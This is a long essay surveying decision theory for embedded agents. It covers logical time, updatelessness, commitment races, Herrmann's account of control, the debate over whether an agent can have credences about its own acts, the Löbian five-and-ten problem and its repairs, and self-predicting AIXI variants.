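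The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses in clock time, but her choice comes first in logical time. One fact precedes another in logical time when computing or proving the second depends on the first. In the depot, the program's result for these frames comes before the van is booked and the arm moves in logical time.

The two orders can't simply be treated separately, because they apply to the same events. Someone who simulated every atom in Newcomb's problem would see money go into box B, or not, and later see the agent's hand move. If her choice is the movement of her hand, then her choice comes after the box is filled, but if the filling depends on her choice, then her choice also comes before it, so the two orders together form a loop.

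Loops also appear without a predictor. The woman with the umbrella takes it because it will keep her dry, so a later fact seems to explain an earlier one. Two programs that can read each other's code may each cooperate because each has proved that the other will, so each program's cooperation depends on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, makes this possible.

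One proposal for removing the loops is to separate a coarse description of an event from a detailed one. "She takes only B" is coarse, while the exact path of her hand is detailed, and the predictor needs only the coarse fact. The order would then be a coarse model of her act, the filling of the boxes, and the act in full physical detail. Similarly, the woman's idea of staying dry comes before she takes the umbrella, and she stays dry afterwards. For the two programs, an abstract proof that they cooperate comes before either runs.

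Causal graphs represent this order badly. Anyone who knows exactly how the agent's hand moved can work out whether she took only B, so the coarse fact is a function of the detailed one. The natural arrow therefore runs from the detailed fact to the coarse one, the opposite of the order we want. A modeller could put the coarse fact first anyway, but she could then add a second copy of it after the act, computed from the movement of the hand. The two copies always have the same value, so no probability in the model distinguishes them, and it isn't clear why she couldn't swap them. If she can, she can't tell from the graph which copy comes before the boxes are filled.

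The source of the logical order is also unclear. Mathematicians can often prove either of two theorems from the other. If the order depends on the method of proof, the decision has a place in logical time only relative to a method, and the output view starts to resemble the model view.

### How early to fix a policy

In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor has filled B only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. She sees both boxes full. Causal and evidential decision theory now agree that she should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend leaving the $1,000, because someone who would take it on seeing both full would usually find B empty. On their theory, she learns from seeing the money that she is choosing the output for the input "B is full", but she still doesn't treat the contents of the box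 as settled when she compares her options.

An agent who acts on the policy that looked best before she received her evidence is "updateless". Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin and asks her for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he gives her $1,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450.

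Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs her $100. An updateless agent pays anyway.

The coin can be replaced by a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is odd or even. An agent who has no idea which it is can make the same calculation and get the same $450. But to stick to that policy, she has to ignore something she could have learned just by thinking, which is called logical updatelessness. In a comment on Chris_Leong's post, the user jessicata explains that such an agent will commit to a policy early in logical time whenever this raises her expected utility, so that even predictors with little computing power can work out what she will do. A policy that takes a year to work out is no use against a predictor that can compute for only a minute.

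An agent who fixes her policy early has hardly thought about it. She loses nothing by this if the policy concerns a coin toss, because she knows the odds and understands the game, but if it concerns mathematics, she can't tell beforehand which facts will help her later and which she would do better not to act on. Learning generally improves her choices, but it can also remove the benefits of being an agent whose act doesn't depend on what she has learned.

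If she learns everything first and then decides what to ignore, her decision will depend on what she has learned, and a predictor can take that into account. If her decision doesn't depend on what she has learned, she has fixed her policy early. Functional decision theory doesn't help her choose when to fix it, because its formula starts from the probabilities and the graph she has at one particular time. Under updatelessness, she therefore has to decide when to stop learning, and she has to make that decision while she still knows little.

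Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, raises a further problem in a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. He writes that ignoring the result of a coin toss makes sense if every possible world exists, since the agent can care about the world in which the coin landed the other way, but that it is much harder to believe in a world where a digit of π is different. Another comment refers to Martín Soto's 2023 draft report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, for an account of this apparent impossibility. Dai says his own attempt to extend updatelessness to logical facts was not very satisfying.

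A compromise is to be updateless about observations but not about calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and she still pays after the coin toss. She gives up the $450 in the version with π. Hardly anyone will ever play that game, so the loss may not matter much, but bargaining can have the same structure, and there the other party may profit from her willingness to keep thinking.

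### Commitment races

Two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Suppose each gets a payoff of 2 if both give way. If only one gives way, she gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, they crash and get −5 each. A driver who waits to see what the other does will give way to anyone who has already committed to driving on. If the other driver knows this, she will commit to driving on.

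*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for "consequentialists", meaning agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care, for example, whether someone's past malice produced their present options. Once threatened, such an agent gives in whenever it expects giving in to have better consequences than refusing. Kokotajlo warns that consequentialists can therefore want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous.

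Suppose that each driver, before thinking about the other in any detail, is 90% confident that the other will give way. Driving on is then worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−5) = 2.2, and giving way is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. If both commit to driving on at this point, they crash, although each made the better choice given her early probabilities. A little more thought about the other's position might have changed those probabilities. But thinking more was also risky, because a driver who worked out that the other would commit would have done best to give way, and the other could have relied on that.

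The race is therefore in logical time. A driver who starts later by the clock can still be ahead if she commits after less reasoning and the other driver can work this out. Thinking about what the other will do can have the same effect as watching her do it. This gives an advantage to the agent who thinks less, which is uncomfortable for a theory of rational choice. Updatelessness doesn't prevent the crash, since both drivers did what seemed best before they learned anything more. To avoid it, they would need to start with similar expectations or share some idea of a fair agreement.

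Whether more intelligent agents would avoid such races is disputed. More intelligence would help them find reliable ways to cooperate, but it would also make their opponents better at exploiting those ways. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist this pressure by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. In notes dated April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and kept only a more modest claim, that if both sides do race and their commitments conflict slightly, the proposed solution can keep the conflict from escalating into disaster.

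Another proposal is a compulsory delay. Each party announces a commitment, which becomes binding only after a fixed period. When the period ends, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what the others have done. The drivers could use this rule if they had a radio and a clock they both trusted. Agents who only model each other have neither, so each would have to guess how much the other had thought before committing.

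## The view that deciding is finding out what one will do

Causal and functional decision theorists disagree about what would be different if an agent chose differently. Some people think an embedded agent doesn't need to answer this question. In their view, her choice is already part of the world she lives in, and when she makes up her mind, she learns which world that is and experiences this learning as choosing.

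In the LessWrong post *Decisions are not about changing the world*, shminux (2018) compares the agent to a car passenger who turns a fake steering wheel. The passenger has a good algorithm for predicting the landscape ahead and experiences its accurate guesses as choices. The post offers this picture because physics seems to leave no room for an agent who changes the world just by deciding to.

On this view, analysing a decision problem means listing the possible worlds, with a probability and a value for each. When twins who reason identically play the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the only possible worlds are one where both cooperate and one where both defect, so the higher payoff for defecting against a cooperator isn't on the list. Functional decision theory is hard to apply because the agent has to suppose impossible things, and this view removes that need.

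### Two full boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) credits to Drescher, the predictor fills box B only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in box A on seeing both full. Suppose again that 99% of its predictions are right. Someone who would leave the $1,000 usually finds B full, and otherwise takes the $1,000 from A, so on average she gets

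0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010.

Someone who always takes both gets $11,000, as with closed boxes.

According to shminux, seeing into the boxes changes nothing. As far as the predictor is concerned, the agent made her decision before she saw them, even if she doesn't know it yet. If she expected to leave the $1,000 and then takes it, she learns that she lives in one of the rare worlds where the predictor was wrong.

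These averages compare kinds of people before anyone has looked into a box, so they are less help to a woman who has looked. If the predictor is never wrong, she can infer from seeing two full boxes that she will leave the $1,000, before she has weighed her options. If deciding were just learning what one will do, she would have decided by looking into a box. She could have learned the same thing from a letter stating the predictor's forecast, and reading a letter isn't deciding. Defenders of the view therefore need to explain which ways of learning about one's own act count as deciding.

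There is also some doubt about whether she observes the money. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* sets two conditions for observing a fact. Whether the fact holds must be independent of the agent's choice, and if it doesn't hold, the choice must make no difference to anything the agent cares about. A sorting robot that reads labels meets both conditions when it chooses how to treat local parcels. That choice doesn't affect whether a parcel is local, and it makes no difference if the parcel is foreign. The woman's case violates the first condition, because whether B is full depends on what she would do on seeing it full. This gives some support to treating the open and closed boxes alike, and it doesn't require her to have made her choice before she looks.

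### Steering wheels that steer

The main objection, which a commenter raised under the post, is that real steering wheels exist and drivers use them to steer. After a crash, people want to know what a driverless car saw and decided, and they don't call its decisions an illusion. The commenter identifies agency with control systems, which experiments can detect in living things and some machines and can show that other things lack. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car towards the verge. The driver turns the wheel the other way and the car returns to its lane, but turning a fake wheel would have no effect. Anyone who recorded the wind, the wheel and the car's position could tell a real wheel from a fake one without a theory of free will.

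In reply, shminux accepts that control systems are useful models of people, but rejects "top-down" causation, in which a free choice could lead from one physical state to several different results. Another commenter pointed out that decisions can have effects without it. Let t be the rule that takes each detailed physical state to the next one, and let f turn a detailed state into a coarse description, such as "still comparing the bins". Let T give the set of coarse states that may follow a coarse state. The two levels are compatible if, for every detailed state l,

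f(t(l)) ∈ T(f(l)).

In the sorting robot, "still comparing" may lead to "left" or "right", although each detailed state leads to only one. We can say that the comparison caused the arm to move left, and also that earlier voltages caused later ones, without supposing that the comparison acted on the voltages. In reply, shminux said that this seems to be a form of compatibilism, the view that choice and physical law can coexist, and raises no problem. But if so, the wheel isn't fake, and the analogy with a passenger is misleading.

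The comparison also leaves out the work an agent must do before she knows what she will do. One commenter describes a game in which two players each pick 0 or 1. The first gets nine times the other's number minus her own, and the second gets ten times the other's number minus her own. In response, shminux lists the four possible worlds with their payoffs and says we need to learn more about the players before we can give these worlds probabilities. An outsider can do this by studying the players, but a player's choice may depend on reasoning she hasn't yet done, and she won't do it if she waits to see which world she lives in. In the replies, shminux denies offering a way to make decisions. Yet the post suggests that the twins would probably be smart enough to cooperate, at least after reading it, and reading it could help them only if it affected what they did.

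### Probabilities that track desirability

Daniel Herrmann's *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023) keeps the idea that an agent learns which world is actual, but gives deliberation a definite role. Herrmann wants a model in which an agent can see herself both as part of nature and as a decision-maker. The model must cover all her reasoning, including about herself, and must leave out anything she is certain won't happen. Because she does only one thing in any single possible world, Herrmann looks for control in her uncertainty about which world is actual, rather than within a single world.

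He uses Richard Jeffrey's notion of desirability. The desirability of a proposition A is the value the agent expects if A is true:

U(A) = Σᵢ U(A and Sᵢ) · P(Sᵢ | A),

where the Sᵢ are the different cases in which A could be true. "It rains" has a desirability just as "I go out" does.

*From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1993) objects that this formula for scoring propositions treats the agent as passive until nature selects a world. For example, if A is "Joe went to get his gun", the formula ignores the possibility that the agent will escape in a taxi. Herrmann can answer that his agent has probabilities for her own later acts, so if she expects to take the taxi, her escape is already part of P. But she still has to forecast her escape, and can't simply assume that she will do whatever is best.

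Jeffrey described an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if she pleases, but his theory doesn't identify which propositions these are. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also starts from a given act and its negation, then models how an agent might divide an act into more specific ones. Herrmann tries to use an agent's probabilities and desirabilities to work out what she takes herself to control.

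His strictest condition, Strong Desirability Tracking, applies to a partition, a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. For each alternative Aₙ there must be some evidence Eₙ that she might learn, such that

U(Aₙ | Eₙ) > U(Aₘ | Eₙ) for every other alternative Aₘ, and

P(Aₙ | L(Eₙ)) = 1.

Here L(Eₙ) means that she learns Eₙ, since Eₙ can be true without her learning it. So for each alternative, there must be some possible evidence that, if she learned it, would make that alternative the best and make her certain of it. Any possible evidence that would make an alternative the best must also make her certain of it. The evidence can be the result of a calculation in her head, or it can be empty if she learns nothing.

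Suppose a woman keeps seedlings in a greenhouse, watered from a tank of rainwater. She thinks there is a 20% chance the tank is empty. An evening at home is worth 10 to her if the tank is full and 0 if it is empty, because the seedlings will die. Going out to water them herself is worth 6 either way. Her neighbour knows whether the tank is empty, and there is a 50% chance he will remember to ring and tell her. If he doesn't ring, staying at home is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she stays. She goes only if he tells her the tank is empty, so her probability of going is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

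She also thinks there is a 30% chance of rain overnight, whether the tank is full or empty. Rain would come too late for the seedlings, but it would refill an empty tank, which is worth another 3. If the tank is full, she slightly prefers a dry night, which is worth another 1.

| | No news | "The tank is empty" |
|---|---|---|
| More desirable act | Staying | Going |
| Probability of going | 0 | 1 |
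| More desirable weather | Dry | Rain |
| Probability of rain | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When she learns that the tank is empty, going becomes better than staying, and rain becomes better than a dry night. She also becomes certain that she will go, but her probability for rain doesn't change. Going and staying therefore meet Herrmann's condition, but rain and a dry night don't.

Some agents have only partial control. If her car sometimes broke down, she could try to go but couldn't be certain of getting there. For such cases, Herrmann requires only that

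P(Aₙ | L(Eₙ)) > P(Aₙ | Eₙ),

so learning the evidence must make the best alternative more likely than the truth of the evidence alone does. If there are more than two alternatives, none of the others may become more likely. Otherwise the best might become slightly more likely while the worst became much more likely, at the expense of one in between. The weather fails this weaker condition too, since an empty tank leaves the chance of rain at 30% whether or not she hears about it.

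### Deciding without a special moment

Before the phone rings, the woman assigns a probability of 0.1 to going and 0.3 to rain. Both numbers are predictions, but she is deciding about going and only predicting rain. Herrmann explains this difference by how each number would change if she learned more, without appealing to a special inner act.

His account also explains why she isn't a passenger. Leaving rain aside, hearing that the tank is empty is worth 6 to her, while an empty tank is worth only 3 on average, because half the time nobody tells her about it and she stays at home. A passenger who could do nothing about the tank would gain nothing from the call. Herrmann uses an inequality of this kind as his most general sign of control, but notes that someone who merely values knowing the truth could also satisfy it.

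Herrmann's account handles the transparent boxes better than the simple claim that deciding is learning does. If the agent trusts an infallible predictor and sees that both boxes are full, she is certain that she will leave the $1,000, and nothing she expects to learn could change this. By Herrmann's test, she is predicting and has no decision to make. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, taking both boxes is more desirable once she sees that both are full, so an agent with complete control would be certain to take both. The account therefore doesn't support the recommendation to leave the $1,000.

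Herrmann accepts that his agent never has a moment of genuine choice, when she could have done something else. She settles once she has learned everything relevant that she will learn before acting. She is then certain of what she will do, and her deliberation is over. This moment can be dated, but it may be only the moment when she learned the last relevant fact.

This view has some odd consequences. An agent doesn't control which of two equally good options she takes, because no news makes either of them better. Herrmann treats that choice as part of the outside world, so if Damascus and Aleppo look equally good to the man, he isn't deciding between them when he picks one. The view also implies that a woman doesn't control whether she poisons her neighbour if nothing she might learn would lead her to do it, though most people would say that she does.

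### Good news and wishful thinking

A small change to the greenhouse example causes a more serious problem. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the tank is empty. If the neighbour doesn't ring, staying is worth 5 and going is worth 6, so she goes. She stays only if he tells her the tank is full. She has as much control as before, but she no longer meets Herrmann's condition. Before any news, staying has a desirability of 10, because she stays only when she knows the tank is full. Going has a desirability of 6, yet without news she is certain to go.

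The problem is that desirability measures the value of learning that she stays, not the value of what staying would cause. Herrmann suggests that causal probabilities could replace the conditional ones, and leaves open whether desirability should change too. This example suggests that it should. If staying without news is scored by its effects, it is worth 5, and she meets the condition again. But she then needs beliefs about causes, which Herrmann had hoped to do without.

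Wishful thinking can also make probabilities track desirability. Suppose that if the woman heard that the tank was empty, she would become 90% confident of rain because she wanted it. Herrmann's condition uses the probabilities she has now. If she knows she is prone to wishful thinking, she expects that the news would make her confident of rain, but she still gives rain itself a 30% chance, so the weather correctly fails the condition.

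The result is different if wishful thinking has already affected her probabilities. Suppose she now gives rain a 90% chance if she hears the tank is empty, 10% if she hears it is full, and 20% if she hears nothing. The weather then meets Herrmann's weaker condition. This need not be a mistake in his account, which concerns what an agent *takes* herself to control. Someone who believes in rain dances presumably takes herself to have some control over the weather. But the woman might instead believe that a kindly saint sends rain whenever she hears that she needs it. Her probabilities would be the same, but she would think the saint controlled the weather. Causal probabilities don't clearly help, since she believes that her hearing the news causes the saint to act.

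Herrmann leaves open whether his conditions are sufficient for control. The example of the saint suggests that they aren't, because they don't require the result to come about through the agent's own weighing of her options. The conditions also can't establish whether she really has control. To test that, someone could tell her on randomly chosen nights that the tank was empty, and record whether she went out and whether it rained. Her trips would depend on what she was told, while the rain would not. But a machine that drove to the greenhouse whenever it received the word "empty" would produce the same record, without any expectation about what it was going to do.

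## Whether an agent can know its choice before making it

A woman opening a menu may know that she will order the red wine, because she always does. It isn't obvious whether she has already decided. If deciding is finding out what one will do, she has nothing left to decide. Mele would say that she can intend to order red without ever having decided to. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that the puzzle can't arise during real deliberation, because someone choosing between red and white shouldn't assign a probability to choosing red.

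Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the claim that an agent can't predict her own choice while deliberating. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. The strong thesis would rule out act credences, which Skyrms's deliberation dynamics and Herrmann's tests for control both rely on.

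Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts the strong thesis but thinks this wording of the weak one is slightly wrong. A deliberator can be certain that she will choose *something* on the list. An option with probability 0 can also remain a serious possibility, just as endless tosses of a fair coin could fail to average half heads, which also has probability 0. Levi's own weak thesis is that a deliberator must regard every option as seriously possible while she deliberates.

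### Betting on one's own acts

Levi and Spohn both start from a link between probabilities and bets. A buyer who thinks 90 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 200 if it rains has a probability of 90/200 = 0.45 for rain.

Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for a person's own acts. Suppose the woman prefers white wine, but would order red for a gain of more than 4. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if she orders red would gain her 5, so she buys it and orders red. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 would gain her only 2, so she refuses it. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases. Her willingness to buy depends on the gain, not this ratio, so no ratio can represent her probability for ordering red.

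Rabinowicz, who gives these figures, replies that the first ticket is attractive only if she is sure she would order red after buying it, since buying a ticket on red is not the same as deciding to order red. She can be sure she would order red only if she is certain of her own rationality. But if she is certain of that and can work out which order is rational, she knows what she will order, which the weak thesis rules out.

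A more cautious version of the argument needs no certainty. Offering a diner a ticket that pays if she orders red wine makes her more likely to order it, so her response can't measure how likely she was to order it before the offer. Rabinowicz objects that this argument would also rule out her having a probability for next week's order, which Levi thinks she can have. One could save that probability by imagining that she forgets each ticket as soon as she buys it, so it can't influence her order. Defenders of the strong thesis can answer that she has no time to forget when she chooses the ticket and the wine together.

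In his own argument, Levi treats the ticket and the wine as one choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that red is now worth 10 to her and white is worth 6. A ticket costs 5 and pays 5 if she orders red.

| | Order red | Order white |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 10 − 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Refuse the ticket | 10 | 6 |

Nothing she can do is worth more than buying the ticket and ordering red, so she should be willing to pay the full value of the prize. Her betting rate for red is then 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will order red, and by the weak thesis ordering white is no longer an option. By the same reasoning, she has no option that she ought to reject. Principles of rational choice would then never exclude anything an agent could still choose. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should have probabilities for her options.

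Rabinowicz answers that being willing to do two things together doesn't make someone willing to do either alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but if he has any doubt that he will change lanes, he shouldn't accelerate. Similarly, the woman shouldn't pay 5 for the ticket if she might order white. Levi replies that she can't have this doubt if buying the ticket and ordering red is one of her options, since she must then believe that she would carry it out if she chose it. If she controls only whether she buys the ticket, she can assign an ordinary probability to ordering red, but then she isn't deliberating about the wine.

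Levi's reply fairly describes her options, but it supports the strong thesis less than it seems to. A ticket that pays her for ordering red also gives her a reason to order red. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, conclude that such interference prevents us from equating degrees of belief with betting rates. The interference makes the bet a bad measure of her credence that she will order red, but it doesn't show that she has no such credence. Levi concedes that act credences need not be incoherent. His considered view is that they are useless in deliberation, because an agent can't use them to work out what her options are worth.

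### Whether act credences do any work

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, points out that people are uncertain what they will do while they deliberate, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. On Levi's view, a woman who at noon gives herself a 50% chance of ordering red wine must lose that probability when she starts deliberating at seven, although she has learned nothing that bears on it. Hájek adds that she can still judge herself more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. Levi could say that petrol was never a serious option, but this doesn't explain how she can compare the other two.

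The gaps in an agent's probabilities also extend to facts connected with its choice. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. Defenders of the strong thesis can accept this, but it makes planning around a choice difficult.

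Information about a predictor can even fix an act credence exactly. In Newcomb's problem, let a be the agent's probability that she will take only box B, and b her probability that the predictor expects this. Suppose she thinks that 99% of people behave as the predictor expects, whichever choice it expects, and that it correctly foresaw 99% of the people who make each choice. Then

a = 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b), and

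b = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a),

so a = b = 0.5. Rabinowicz gives the general form of these equations, but notes that evidential decision theory needs only the probabilities of the predictions given the acts. An agent could have those and leave the others undefined. Levi concludes that predicaments like Newcomb's problem, as people usually describe them, are not proper decision problems. This is consistent, but it dismisses a problem that people seem able to face and think about.

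Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that the disagreement is largely terminological or relative to the model. They still defend a version of the strong thesis, which they connect with what philosophers call "transparency". A person asked whether she believes it is raining usually looks at the sky rather than into her own mind. Similarly, if she asks herself while deliberating whether she will order red, she answers by considering whether to order it, whereas an outsider would answer by predicting her choice.

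Rabinowicz mentions another way to reconcile the two sides. One part of the mind may assign a probability to ordering red while the part that chooses doesn't use it. A machine could certainly work this way, storing a forecast in memory that its choosing procedure never reads. Such a machine could know its choice beforehand and still make it by comparing its options, but problems arise if the choosing procedure reads the forecast.

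### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant's main example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about the money. Suppose it has inferred from its own program that it will take the $5. Taking the $10 then has probability 0, so the usual formula for conditional probability gives 0/0 when the agent tries to evaluate that option.

Hájek has long argued, on other grounds, that this formula is the wrong definition of conditional probability. An agent that treated conditional probabilities as basic could believe that taking the $10 would certainly gain it $10, but the rules of probability would also permit it to believe that it would gain nothing. Removing the division by zero therefore doesn't determine what the agent should believe.

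A version with proofs instead of probabilities shows how an agent can come to hold the wrong belief. There are two programs, each of which can refer to the code of both. The agent's program, A, has three lines:

1. Search for a long but limited time for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
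3. Otherwise, return 10.

The universe's program, U, has two lines:

1. If A returns 10, return 10.
2. If A returns 5, return 5.

U returns the amount the agent takes. If the search is long enough, the agent always returns 5. One would expect it to return 10, because the obvious sentence for it to prove has x = 5 and y = 10, which doesn't trigger the second line.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P:

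□(□P → P) → □P.

According to Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove "if the system proves S, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can prove anyway, though we might expect a good system to prove this for every sentence.

Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. A long enough search will then find a proof of P, or of another sentence with x greater than y. Either way, A returns 5.
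3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A doesn't return 10. In ordinary logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true, or □P → P.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can carry them out too. This gives □(□P → P).
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
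8. The search finds a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. "If A returns 10 then U returns 0" and "if A returns 10 then U returns 10" are both true because A doesn't return 10. The first sentence is a spurious counterfactual, and the agent errs by using it to score the $10 note. The agent makes the same error about its own act that a program made about another algorithm in the earlier example from Soares and Fallenstein. By acting on the spurious counterfactual, the agent also makes it true.

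People also have strange thoughts about acts they know they won't perform. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the $10 and thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5. This is harmless because she still concludes that the $5 is worse. Her knowledge that she will take the $10 also comes from comparing the notes, whereas the program gives the $10 note a low score because it won't take it. Foreknowledge seems compatible with choosing as long as the scores don't depend on it in this way. The scores can legitimately depend on foreknowledge when someone else has acted on a prediction of the choice, as Death has in the Death in Damascus problem.

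### Why more thinking doesn't help

A longer search makes this agent do worse, because a short search ends before it reaches the spurious proof and the agent then takes the $10 by default. The agent also can't learn of its error from experience, because if it always takes the $5, it never observes the result of taking the $10.

The example is slightly unfair, since only a proof in favour of the $5 can change what this agent does. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that searches for short proofs first and acts on the first one that compares the notes. It takes the $10, because U is so simple that the genuine proof is very short. But suppose U is instead a convoluted program that provably pays the same amounts. The genuine proof must then analyse code that the spurious proof can skip, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

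Making the agent unsure of its hardware doesn't help much either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it thinks it would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The chance of this is one in a million, and the repair would cost $1,000. Taking the $10 no longer has probability 0, so the formula gives it a value, but that value is $10 − $1,000 = −$990, and the agent takes the $5. The agent may be right about cosmic rays, but it wouldn't lose $990 if it took the $10 with its circuits undamaged.

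### Repairs and what they cost

One repair, known as "playing chicken with the universe", has the agent's program begin by searching for a proof that the agent will *not* return some option. If it finds such a proof, the agent returns that option.

Suppose the agent could find a proof of P. It can also prove from U's code that if A returns 10 then U returns 10. Since U can't return both 0 and 10, together these prove that A doesn't return 10. If the agent found this proof, it would return 10, and its proof system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the agent can't find a proof of P, and it takes the $10 by default. The first search has to run somewhat longer than the main one to cover the extra steps needed to prove that A doesn't return 10.

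The rule in effect makes the agent conform to Levi's weak thesis, because the agent can't rule out any option while deliberating. The two programs still determine which note it will take, and an onlooker with more time could prove which one, but the agent acts before it reaches that proof.

This repair is risky if the proof system is unsound. A car that wrongly accepted a proof that it would never drive off a bridge would drive off it. The rule also makes the agent respond badly to reliable information about itself. Suppose it plays the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. If it saw both boxes full, it could infer that it would leave the $1,000 behind, and the rule would make it take the money. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1 million. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point that if an agent does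 the opposite of whatever a predictor tells it, either the predictor is inaccurate or it doesn't share its prediction.

Another repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random. Suppose the agent faces the two notes 1,000 times and, in 1% of the rounds on average, ignores its reasoning and picks a note at random. It will take the $10 about five times this way and learn that doing so gains it $10. After that, exploring costs it about $25 in every 1,000 rounds, because it still takes the $5 about five times.

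The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the others. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent too sure of which action it will take should take a different one, so exploration is closely related to playing chicken. But exploration requires many similar choices whose bad outcomes the agent can survive.

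Exploring can also mislead an agent about the consequences of an action. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. If the applicant steals only as a rare random act, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may see no point in punishing it, so stealing looks profitable. But an applicant who stole as a matter of policy would seem far less trustworthy and probably wouldn't get the job.

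A different approach is for the agent to reason as if it had forgotten what it knows about its choice. It assumes only that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected gain is

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p,

which is highest when p = 0, so it takes the $10. It doesn't have to divide by zero or take any random acts. It can also keep its self-knowledge somewhere else in its memory, much as in the divided mind that Rabinowicz describes.

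It is hard to know what to erase. With transparent boxes, the agent also has to erase the fact that box B is full, because this reveals its choice. Suppose also that leaving the $1,000 leads to a second choice between $1,000 and $2,000, while taking both boxes leads to one between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has erased its preference for more money can't predict its second choice, so it can't score the first. It can avoid this problem by choosing a policy for both choices together. But it still has to work out which facts about the world depend on the ones it has erased. This is very close to the problem Yudkowsky and Soares left open of how a change in one logical fact would affect the others.

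### Agents that predict themselves

The recent paper *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, studies a variant of AIXI, a universal agent that learns from all computable hypotheses. Ordinary AIXI treats its acts as inputs that need no explanation. The variant, joint AIXI, treats the whole history of acts and observations as the output of one unknown process, and predicts both with a single mixture of hypotheses, ξ.

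This mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so 0/0 never arises. But each act that the agent considers also counts as evidence about the world. If w is the initial weight of a hypothesis ν, its weight after the past history h and a possible act a is

w · ν(h, a) / ξ(h, a).

When the agent conditions on an act, hypotheses that made the act more probable gain weight. The score of an act that the agent hardly ever takes might therefore come mainly from strange worlds in which the agent does take it, as in the cosmic ray example.

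Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's model can fail even in a trivial environment that returns the agent's last act, 0 or 1, as its reward. For some infinite sequence of acts, the probability the model assigns to the correct next reward falls below a fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. So the probability it assigns to all the correct rewards so far shrinks towards zero, whereas in ordinary AIXI's model that probability stays above a fixed positive number.

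No computer program could generate such a sequence of acts. Wyeth and Hutter choose the worst case because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they can't assume its acts follow a pattern it can learn. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce the sequence, or whether it would behave badly in reasonable environments.

They also prove that the model learns every computable deterministic environment, whatever acts the agent takes, if the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some hypotheses allow the history to stop. With rescaling, the model's probability for the correct next observation approaches 1. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds when the environment involves chance.

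Joint AIXI can't include itself among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, describes agents that can. These agents have beliefs about whole universes, including themselves, and predict their own actions together with their observations. The main technical difficulty is a regress that can arise when two such agents meet. If one adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, which may change its own policy, and the other may then have to revise its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that avoids this regress because it can reason consistently about universes whose agents also use it.

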